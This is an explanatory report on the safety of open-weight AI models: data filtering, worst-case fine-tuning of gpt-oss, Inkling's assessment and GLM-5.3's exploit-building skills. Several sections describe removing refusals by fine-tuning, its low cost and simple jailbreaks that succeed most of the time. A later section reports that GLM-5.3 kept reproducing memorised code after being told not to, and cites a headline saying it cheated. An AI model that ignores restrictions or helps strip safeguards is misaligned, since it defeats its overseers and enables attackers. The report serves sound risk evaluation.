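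This resistance is large compared with other defences but small in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips and used less than 0.06 per cent as much text as the model had trained on. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can easily run thousands. They expect an attacker to have more trouble finding good training data, and point out that the WMDP documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. That total includes writing the test, so the documents alone would cost less. But an attacker would need more dangerous material than WMDP contains, which would be harder to collect.

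### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

Filtering failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary, because they could still read and reason about text on subjects missing from their training data. An attacker could supply papers in the same way, or connect the model to a search engine.

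O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the papers may not need the model. That is reasonable if the person only wants to look up a fact. But a more capable model could still help by explaining the papers, combining their findings or working out what to do next, and multiple-choice questions don't measure that kind of help.

Circuit breaking did resist this attack, and adding it to a filtered model gave better protection against several others. But every defence failed when fine-tuning was combined with information in the prompt. Because a filtered model can still use information it is given, a hosted provider could leave dangerous knowledge out of the model and give only vetted users, such as biologists, a database of the missing papers so that they could work normally.

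Filtering also doesn't suit every kind of harm. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. They also trained models on false statements about biological threats, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps by exposing the models to the subject.

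### Larger models and hacking skills

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading developers already do some basic data filtering. It proposes removing individual tokens, because deleting whole documents can throw away useful text. Filtering is also the usual safeguard for AI models that work with genes and proteins. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. How well this filtering would survive fine-tuning was an open question when they released the models.

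The 2026 evidence on model size is encouraging but comes from models smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*. In tests on language models with up to 1.8 billion weights, filtering reduced unwanted abilities more in larger models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a step to filtering and also got better results as their models grew. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, once every 50 training steps, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

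They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion weights, the filtered model needed 100,000 tokens, and the model with the extra step needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. At 113 million weights, it needed only three times as many. The extra step did little harm to general ability, but it made the model somewhat worse at biology, which overlaps with medicine.

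These figures make filtering alone look much weaker than it did in *Deep Ignorance*, where it withstood 305 million tokens, but the two tests measured different things. A model may learn to predict medical papers from their style and vocabulary before it learns many facts, so matching an unfiltered model's predictions could be easier than answering specialist questions. Even with the extra step, the attack needed only about 0.01% as much text as the original training. Developers should be careful about quoting either result as the strength of filtering in general.

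Hacking is harder to filter than biology. Much of the dangerous biology was in a small share of the documents, but people who attack software rely on the same knowledge of programming languages, networks and common mistakes as people who maintain it. Removing only hacking manuals would leave most of this knowledge in the model, while removing the rest would make the model bad at programming, and few customers would want it. Lermen and colleagues raised this objection to filtering in 2023.

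TAR's cybersecurity score of 28.6 per cent after the attacks looks promising, but it comes from multiple-choice questions, which do not measure whether a model can break into a network. The independent retest covered only TAR's biology version. Neither *Deep Ignorance* nor *DETER* tested cybersecurity, so their results give little reason to expect that filtering could make a strong programming model safe to publish.

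### What outside researchers need

Most of this research depended on access to weights. Lermen and colleagues could test Llama 2-Chat because Meta had published its weights, and Qi and colleagues could check the claims about TAR because its developers had published the defended model. If a company announced a similar safeguard for a hosted model, outsiders would have to take most of the claim on trust. *Deep Ignorance* also required control over the training data. The team released the finished models so that others could study what filtering changes inside them.

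*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examined how researchers get access to models. The study, for the AI governance research centre GovAI, reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and included interviews with 12 researchers. In 32 of the papers, researchers studied models that they or their employer had built. Another 22 used openly available models, and only six relied on an API alone. The review began with papers from five AI labs, which partly explains why so many used in-house models. Among the 18 papers from universities, ten used open models and five used an API.

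Whether researchers needed weights depended on what they were studying. Eight of the 15 papers on evaluation, which mostly measured how models behave, used an API at least in part. None of the 25 papers on interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) relied on an API alone, because the researchers had to see or change numbers inside the network. Seven of the people interviewed, all at universities, said they often chose projects based on the access they had. Eight interviewees said that API providers revealed too little about their models. In one published study, the author attributed a model's behaviour to a kind of training and later learned that the model had never had it.

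Open weights did not solve every problem either, because seven of the 12 brought up abilities that appeared only in the largest models, and the open models of the time were too weak to show them. Bucknall and Trager therefore proposed special APIs for trusted researchers that would offer fine-tuning, the probability of each possible token, more information about training, and model versions that stay available after newer ones come out. OpenAI has gone against two of these proposals by closing its fine-tuning service and retiring old models.

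*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access for outside testers into three levels. Two of its five authors had led *Deep Ignorance*.

| Access | What testers can do | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-box** | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Obvious dangers, but they can't try enough requests to rule out others |
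| **Grey-box** | Also see token probabilities and some internal activity, and fine-tune on their own data | A better estimate of the worst the model could do |
| **White-box** | Also inspect all internal activity, change it, and set their own goal for training | The most accurate picture, including abilities that ordinary questions miss |

An ordinary API gives black-box access. Hosted fine-tuning adds one form of grey-box access, but a provider that screens training files for harmful examples will also block researchers who want to test what those examples do. Open weights give white-box access to anyone with the hardware and skill to use it, but they don't include the training data or the developer's own test results.

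A developer can also give testers deeper access while keeping the weights under its control. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting testers examine a model's internal activity through a special API or at the company's offices. Testers could leak commercial secrets or details of weaknesses in the safeguards. This access also requires staff time and the company's consent, and a company may be reluctant to help critics.

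Outside testers also often have little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most outside evaluations before release, but the testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time they can run existing tests but have little chance to design new ones or repeat those that fail. Researchers who download a model need no permission and can study it for years, but by the time they can start, everyone else has access to the weights too.

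## Testing the worst case before release: OpenAI's gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before releasing them, it had to estimate how dangerous other people could make them. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests, and gpt-oss-120b did well on such tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it answered safely 97.9 per cent of the time when requests about non-violent crime were combined with known jailbreaks, compared with 98.0 per cent for the hosted model o4-mini. But these figures describe the model as released, before anyone has modified it. Two years earlier, Lermen and colleagues had shown that nearly all of a downloaded model's refusals could be removed for less than $200.

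In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tested versions of gpt-oss-120b that the company never meant to publish. They fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology and in hacking, then compared these versions with other models.

The release also had benefits. The larger model has 117 billion weights but fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes. The licence lets anyone change the models and sell products built on them. On a test of realistic health conversations, the larger model nearly matched o3, one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models. The larger model scored lower on exam questions in African languages, with 72.3 per cent in Swahili and 62.4 per cent in Yoruba, compared with 84.6 per cent in French.

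### An attacker with OpenAI's own tools

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch.

They began by removing the refusals with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for each subject:

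- The biology version learned to search the web while it reasoned. Its training data included public and internal sets of biology questions, and laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors for the model to find.
- The hacking version practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, contest puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. It had a command line with standard security tools and a web browser. The team blocked sites that contained solutions.

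OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, also covers AI that speeds up AI research. Wallace and colleagues left this risk out because gpt-oss was far from posing it and they did not expect fine-tuning to change that.

Under the framework, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both biology and hacking, so the team used o3 as the main closed comparison. The open comparisons were DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The team did not fine-tune these three models, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become.

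### How the retrained model compared

OpenAI used four main biology tests. The table shows how the retrained model compared with o3 and the open models.

| Test | Expert baseline | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Long written answers about biological threats** | 20% | Lower | About level with all three |
| **Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print** | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
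| **Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA)** | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| **Finding errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench)** | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly above all three |

The retrained model beat the expert baseline only on the long written answers. The released model had scored zero on those because it refused to answer, so that score didn't measure how well it could answer.

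TroubleshootingBench was a new test built from 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were not online. Even the original gpt-oss scored higher than the other open models. It still scored below the experts and o3, but the result shows that the release added to what open models could do.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

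Training gpt-oss to hack made little difference. On professional-level challenges, the retrained model scored 3 points below o3, and its small gain over the original could have been due to chance. No model completed any of five simulated attacks on computer networks without help. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals did not help, and the browser helped only 4 per cent of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach.

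An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so Wallace and colleagues used

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where α allows for the similarity between attempts. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching open-source code on their own computer, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably alert its defenders.

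### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent.

Some of these changes affected the evidence. After METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overstated the models' performance and retested all the models. It also added training data on finding errors in procedures, created TroubleshootingBench, and reported refusals separately from other failures. It declined to set up every test to pick the best of several attempts, because it expected little gain. It rejected a proposal to drop ProtocolQA, which it considered imperfect but uniquely informative.

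METR (2025) reports that it made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent, and that it considered five of the urgent ones fully implemented. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven suggestions for drawing out more of the model's capabilities, but only two of its six proposals for extra tests.

The review was narrow because OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out in 14 working days and did not ask METR whether to publish the weights. The reviewers first saw results from a retrained o4-mini, not from gpt-oss. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, but it said its conclusions had not changed. Under these conditions the reviewers could usefully correct the method,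 but their review was not an independent endorsement of the release.

### The argument for publishing

OpenAI's case for publishing the weights was roughly this:

1. OpenAI's own fine-tuning showed about as much dangerous ability as an attacker could get from gpt-oss.
2. The retrained model was generally no more capable than o3, which was below High.
3. Other open models were already nearly as capable in biology.
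4. Publishing gpt-oss would therefore add little risk.

Wallace and colleagues left the final decision to a wider process at OpenAI. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the retrained model did not reach High in biology or hacking.

### Whether an attacker could do better

The simulated attacker was stronger than most real ones. OpenAI used the training software behind its own reasoning models, and a novice could not have assembled some of the datasets. The team also tried other ways to improve the hacking version, such as training it on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, but none added more than four percentage points.

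But the training sets were small and did not include previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools were also basic, and other researchers had got better results by dividing work among several copies of a model. The team did not try to restore the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data, although o4-mini, which was trained on about twice as much biology text, did no better. OpenAI's model card says the hacking scores are likely to be lower bounds.

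OpenAI also excluded attackers with more resources from the scope of the review. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate reasons and then publishes the new weights. Someone with bad intentions could download those weights without paying for the retraining, so an attacker's own budget does not limit what they can use.

In a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers should describe the attacker in detail before they test. Zhang lists six attributes, including technical skill, money and available time. OpenAI specified its attacker's skill and budget but not how long the attacker could keep working, which matters because a downloaded model stays available indefinitely. Zhang also cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger,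 who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. OpenAI's test is therefore good evidence of what a skilled team could do with 2025 methods, but it does not set an upper limit on what attackers could do.

### o3 as the yardstick

Comparing gpt-oss with o3 is reassuring only if o3 was below High, and that was a close judgement. METR notes that o3 had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Whether a model beats experts also depends on the baseline. On the test of practical knowledge, every model beat the cutoff for the top fifth of individual experts (63 per cent), but none beat the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question (80 per cent).

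OpenAI has not published which baselines a model must pass to count as High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or its reasoning. Outsiders can therefore check the scores but not whether they justify the "below High" rating. METR considered this the main unresolved problem.

The comparison also left out OpenAI's controls over a hosted model like o3. In the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get through jailbreaks or by splitting a task into harmless-looking parts. The biology comparison therefore assumes that o3's safeguards gave no protection. If they gave some, publishing an equally capable model would add risk.

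However, this would matter less if both models were well below the level at which they could help a novice cause severe harm. The argument for release therefore depends heavily on the High threshold, which is the part of the argument that outsiders know least about.

### Small steps between open models

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Two more open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out during testing, and OpenAI concluded that they were advanced enough that gpt-oss would not significantly move the frontier. The same gpt-oss weights therefore looked less risky after other companies had published theirs.

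This reasoning is sound for a single release, because an attacker who already has Kimi K2 gains little from a similar model, but it cannot justify a long series of releases, because the small increases in risk add up. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. The High threshold in OpenAI's framework could stop such a series, but the framework applies only to OpenAI.

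One open model can also help a developer build another. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling. A release can therefore increase future risk even if the model is no more dangerous than those already available.

Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run. At early-2025 prices, the chips needed for DeepSeek R1 cost about ten times as much as the single chip that can run gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how easy models are to use or fine-tune. If two models are equally capable, more people, including more attackers, can afford to run the one that needs cheaper hardware.

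### Better tools for the same weights

Although the published weights do not change, the tools used with them improve. Many of the hacking version's failures involved managing time and using tools, and better software could prevent some of them. Fine-tuning has also become easier, since Microsoft now offers hosted fine-tuning for gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss was below High therefore becomes less certain over time, and nobody can recall the model if a later test contradicts that finding.

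The finding that gpt-oss adds little to the risk from other open models should hold for longer. By July 2026, attackers had access to stronger open models. On a widely used test of repairing real software, gpt-oss-120b had scored 62.4 per cent, while the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 80.0 per cent. An attacker with enough hardware now has little reason to start from gpt-oss. But because the stronger models are available to everyone, the total risk may still have grown.

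Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued. They thought safe releases would then require both new methods, such as making models resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and better defences in society.

### Inkling's assessment in 2026

Thinking Machines used a worst-case test for Inkling, the model it published on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion weights and accepts images and sound as well as text. Later that month, Thinking Machines described three kinds of test for Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small:

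- Internal tests covered knowledge and practical ability related to weapons and hacking, along with a broad range of other misuse. They also paired harmful requests with similar harmless ones in text, images and audio, across 17 languages.
- Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked at general misuse and Handshake AI at conversations with vulnerable people. FAR.AI tested for dangerous abilities in hacking and weapons-related science, while Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage by the model itself.
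- A fine-tuning study tried to bring out the most dangerous abilities that Inkling could have after release.

Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The outside tests covered more kinds of harm than the review of gpt-oss, and the testers examined the model itself instead of only commenting on a method.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the company also tested versions with their refusals suppressed, but it gives no scores for those versions. Its scores for general ability support the conclusion on hacking. On a test of command-line work, Inkling scored 63.8 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7 per cent. The evidence on audio is weaker because the card gives no audio scores for other open models.

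Thinking Machines went further than OpenAI by also considering whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility could make harmful abilities much easier to use. It did this because, it wrote, finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient" to justify release. Even the compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of chip memory, far more than gpt-oss-120b, but Tinker lets customers retrain Inkling without owning that hardware.

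Thinking Machines still has no settled way to measure the worst case. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invites researchers to study how quickly safeguards fail as an attacker uses more time, data or effort, and treats measuring marginal risk as an open problem.

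## An open-weight model with strong hacking skills: GLM-5.3

Thinking Machines had judged that Inkling would add little to the risk from existing open models. Two weeks after it explained that judgement, on 14 August 2026, the Beijing developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3, an open model with much stronger hacking skills. Z.AI warned that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. By early September, anyone could download the weights.

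### Two weeks for selected users

Z.AI made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2, whose weights it had published in June. The company gave the model many practice tasks in closed environments and rewarded it for finding software flaws. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's hacking ability then developed faster than the company had expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, says that Z.AI had wanted the model to get better at finding flaws and was surprised that it also got much better at exploiting them.

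Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore had the starting point for GLM-5.3 and lacked only the training tasks and computing power. OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss for hacking had made little difference, but Z.AI's training more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on a test of exploitation. So a model's scores on release day can greatly understate what somebody may later achieve by training it further.

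Z.AI first limited GLM-5.3's most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. It then widened access through its API and later published the weights, which ended the restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict their strongest hacking tools, but their restrictions are open-ended. Z.AI's delay didn't apply to a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, whose weights it published while it was still testing the main model. People had already been using Flash under the name Ox Alpha.

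OpenAI president Greg Brockman responded on 17 August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing product, so independent tests are a better guide.

### What an ExploitBench score means

Most published figures for GLM-5.3 come from ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains the procedure. For each flaw, the model receives a version of V8 that still has the flaw, along with the patch that repairs it. The model then writes the most powerful attack it can, and software runs the attack to test what it achieves.

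A model can earn up to 16 points per flaw. It earns the first points for steps such as reaching the faulty code and crashing V8, more for reading and changing memory that should be off limits, and more again for controlling which instruction the program runs next. It earns all 16 for reaching the last stage, arbitrary code execution, meaning the program will run any code the attacker chooses.

Suppose a model tries to exploit eight flaws, each worth up to 16 points. It achieves arbitrary code execution on one, earning 16 points, and gets halfway on the other seven, earning 8 points each. It scores 72 of 128 possible points (16 + 7 × 8), or 56 per cent, but has built a complete exploit for only one flaw in eight, or 12.5 per cent.

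Z.AI's and Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3 differ because they measure different things. Z.AI reported the share of points the model earned, which was 54.4 per cent. Anthropic counted complete exploits, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives its result as 50 in 410 attempts, or about 12 per cent. Reading Z.AI's figure as a success rate would overestimate how often the model produces a complete exploit by more than fourfold.

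The two measures can differ widely. In a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot announced in July 2026, scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench without achieving arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws.

### How GLM-5.3 did in outside tests

CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Anthropic published its results on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which cites CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a public body, followed on 30 October. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the institute's tests in detail in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), which also gives CAISI's score. All three organisations used ExploitBench, but they counted results differently.

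| Tester | What it counted | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Z.AI** | Points, combining three attempts per flaw | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0%; GLM-5.2: 24.4% |
| **CAISI** | Points, taking the best of three attempts per flaw | about 61% | – |
| **Japan's institute** | Points, from one attempt per flaw | 52.1% | Opus 4.8: 32.6%; GLM-5.2: 21.0% |
| **Japan's institute** | Arbitrary code execution, from one attempt per flaw | 7 of 41 (17%) | GLM-5.2: none |
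| **Anthropic** | Complete exploits, from 410 attempts | 50 (12%) | Mythos Preview: 56 (14%) |

Anthropic had an interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous, because it competes with Z.AI and had recently accused the company of secretly copying Claude. But Japan's institute, which sells no AI, measured a slightly higher rate of complete exploits than Anthropic did.

GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview were only six successes apart in Anthropic's test, a gap that could easily be chance. GLM-5.3 was therefore about as good at this task as the model Anthropic had kept from the public in April. It was still well behind the summer's best closed models, which achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws when the US and UK institutes tested them with system-level safeguards off.

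In the first run by Japan's institute, by contrast, GLM-5.3 scored only 3.8 per cent, well below GLM-5.2. The testers read the records and found that on 32 of the 41 flaws the model had never called the tool that grades attacks, so anything it had written scored nothing. They changed three settings, mostly to give the model back its own earlier reasoning, and it then called the tool 181 times instead of 19. Publishing the first result would have wrongly reassured defenders. On 2 October, when GLM-5.3 had been public for about a month, the institute had reported, after testing GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit-building had spread to open models only to a limited extent.

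ExploitBench also leaves out much of a real attack. The test runs V8 alone, without the protections that confine an attacker who takes over part of a browser. All the flaws are known, and the model's training data may have included descriptions of them, so a high score doesn't show that the model can find new ones.

Anthropic's other tests partly fill these gaps. One consisted of 100 tasks that required taking control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 per cent, Mythos Preview on 6 per cent and GLM-5.2 on none. In a separate trial, one researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. According to Vonk, the model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is the most worrying result, but it comes from a single trial run by an expert, so it can't show how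 often a criminal would succeed.

The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole attack. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes 13 simulated attacks, based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route into a network and recover from its failures. It completed three of them at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

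Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, code memorised from training helped the model. A model that has memorised the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this doesn't work for a flaw that was already in the original. Scores on such tests may therefore overstate how well a model finds real flaws. In another test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so.

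### How often the safeguards failed

In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios, so they required no workaround.

CAISI's July tests of GLM-5.2 suggest why. The model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which are requests for an exploit with no stated malicious purpose. Such a request looks just like one from a professional security tester, and published weights have to work the same way for everyone.

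All these tests measure what people can do by prompting alone. Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model, and Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Lermen and colleagues spent $200 to do the same to Llama 2-Chat, which has less than a tenth as many weights. Even $1,200 would hardly deter a criminal group, so better refusal training would mainly have affected people who used GLM-5.3 through somebody else's servers.

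### Measuring the gap between open and closed models

The capability gap is how many months the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones on a given kind of task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it for hacking in July 2026, a month before GLM-5.3. It tested an open model, looked for the earlier closed model with the most similar results, and counted the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

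AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as working out what an unfamiliar program does or attacking a website. The easiest tasks needed some technical background, and the hardest needed at least ten years of experience in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task.

The other was a set of simulated company networks. The main one had about 20 machines and required 32 steps in order, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts.

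| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| **Short tasks** | Level with Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| **32-step network attack** | Level with Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| **Cost per short task, where both models always succeeded** | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |
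| **Cost of one full-length network attempt** | about $46, against $85 for Opus 4.5 | $1.19, against $85 for Opus 4.5 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than a closed model seven months older, which was not among the best at hacking at the time. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes the strongest open model on each test, and other open models can be further behind. AISI also considered the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. When a model stalled, the testers could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long task.

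AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not adjust its set-up to get the best from them. Japan's institute later showed how much a poor set-up can affect results. AISI's cost figures use the developers' advertised prices, which do not include the cost of running a model on one's own chips. The simulated networks also had no one defending them.

AISI warned that the July figure could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large improvement it had seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that April. Kimi K3's results suggested that they would not do so soon. In the 32-step network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts but built no complete exploits. Citing this result, The Batch suggested in August that alarm about open models might exceed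 the threat.

GLM-5.3 came out about four weeks after Kimi K3 and built complete exploits about as often as Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.AI had released GLM-5.3's weights by early September, so on this one skill the open-weight model was a little under five months behind. That is shorter than the six to 12 months Anthropic predicted in June, but it is a rough estimate that rests mainly on one company's test.

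### What defenders can do in the time they have

After a closed model with a new hacking skill appears, defenders who can use it have a few months to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a similar model. If that gap is 4 to 7 months, a hospital supplier that waits three months for access to the closed model has one to four months left.

Z.AI's delay added two weeks to this time. Serious flaws found by Mythos took about two weeks on average to patch, so the delay allowed at most one round of patches, and only for flaws the selected partners had already found and reported.

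Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their own computer. It recommends that they put more effort into securing their systems and less into requiring guardrails, on the grounds that dangerous models can't be kept from bad actors. The narrowing gap is a good reason to secure systems, but it doesn't follow that governments should put less effort into guardrails. If restrictions on a closed model delay attackers by five months, defenders can use that time to fix their systems, though the delay is worth much less if they don't.

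### Flaws found, and cheaper tools for small teams

GLM-5.3 also helps people who defend software. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, before the launch, Z.AI tested the model on real programs with researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that 1,097 of the flaws were of medium or high severity and that some were about 40 years old.

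Outsiders can check very few of these flaws. At launch, Z.AI had disclosed 53 in its public ledger and was keeping the other 2,383 secret, as news.baeke.info (2026) reported. Secrecy is reasonable while maintainers fix the flaws, but until it ends, outsiders have to trust Z.AI and its partners about the total.

Z.AI also reported that GLM-5.3 had the best score of any model on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description. It scored 84.5 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5. The difference amounts to about 11 of the 1,507 tasks in a single run, which is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is the better model. A high CyberGym score also doesn't translate directly into useful discoveries. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that when CyberGym's creators had models look for new flaws, people had to check 759 crashes by hand to confirm nine. A small team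 with a cheap model could spend most of its time checking crashes.

The model's price still matters to such a team. Japan's institute estimated that reaching the first stage of an ExploitBench task took about $3.70 of computing with GLM-5.3 and $7.26 with Opus 4.8. The whole test of 41 flaws cost about $679. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that Z.AI launched OpenVuln, a service that scans a project's code with GLM-5.3.

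Small teams outside the vetted programmes may gain the most. A security tester in Nairobi or Jakarta can use GLM-5.3 without anyone's approval, and no classifier will interrupt them when they write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. A foreign government can't switch off their copy the way the US government switched off Fable in June. If they ran the model themselves, they could also keep a client's code on their own machines. But GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights and needs at least ten Nvidia H100 chips even at reduced precision, so most small teams will use a hosting company and have to trust it with the code.

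Irregular advises organisations to check how reliably GLM-5.3 follows restrictions before letting it run unsupervised. The advice applies to defenders too, since a tool that doesn't follow its instructions could damage the network it is meant to test.

### Little public evidence of criminal use

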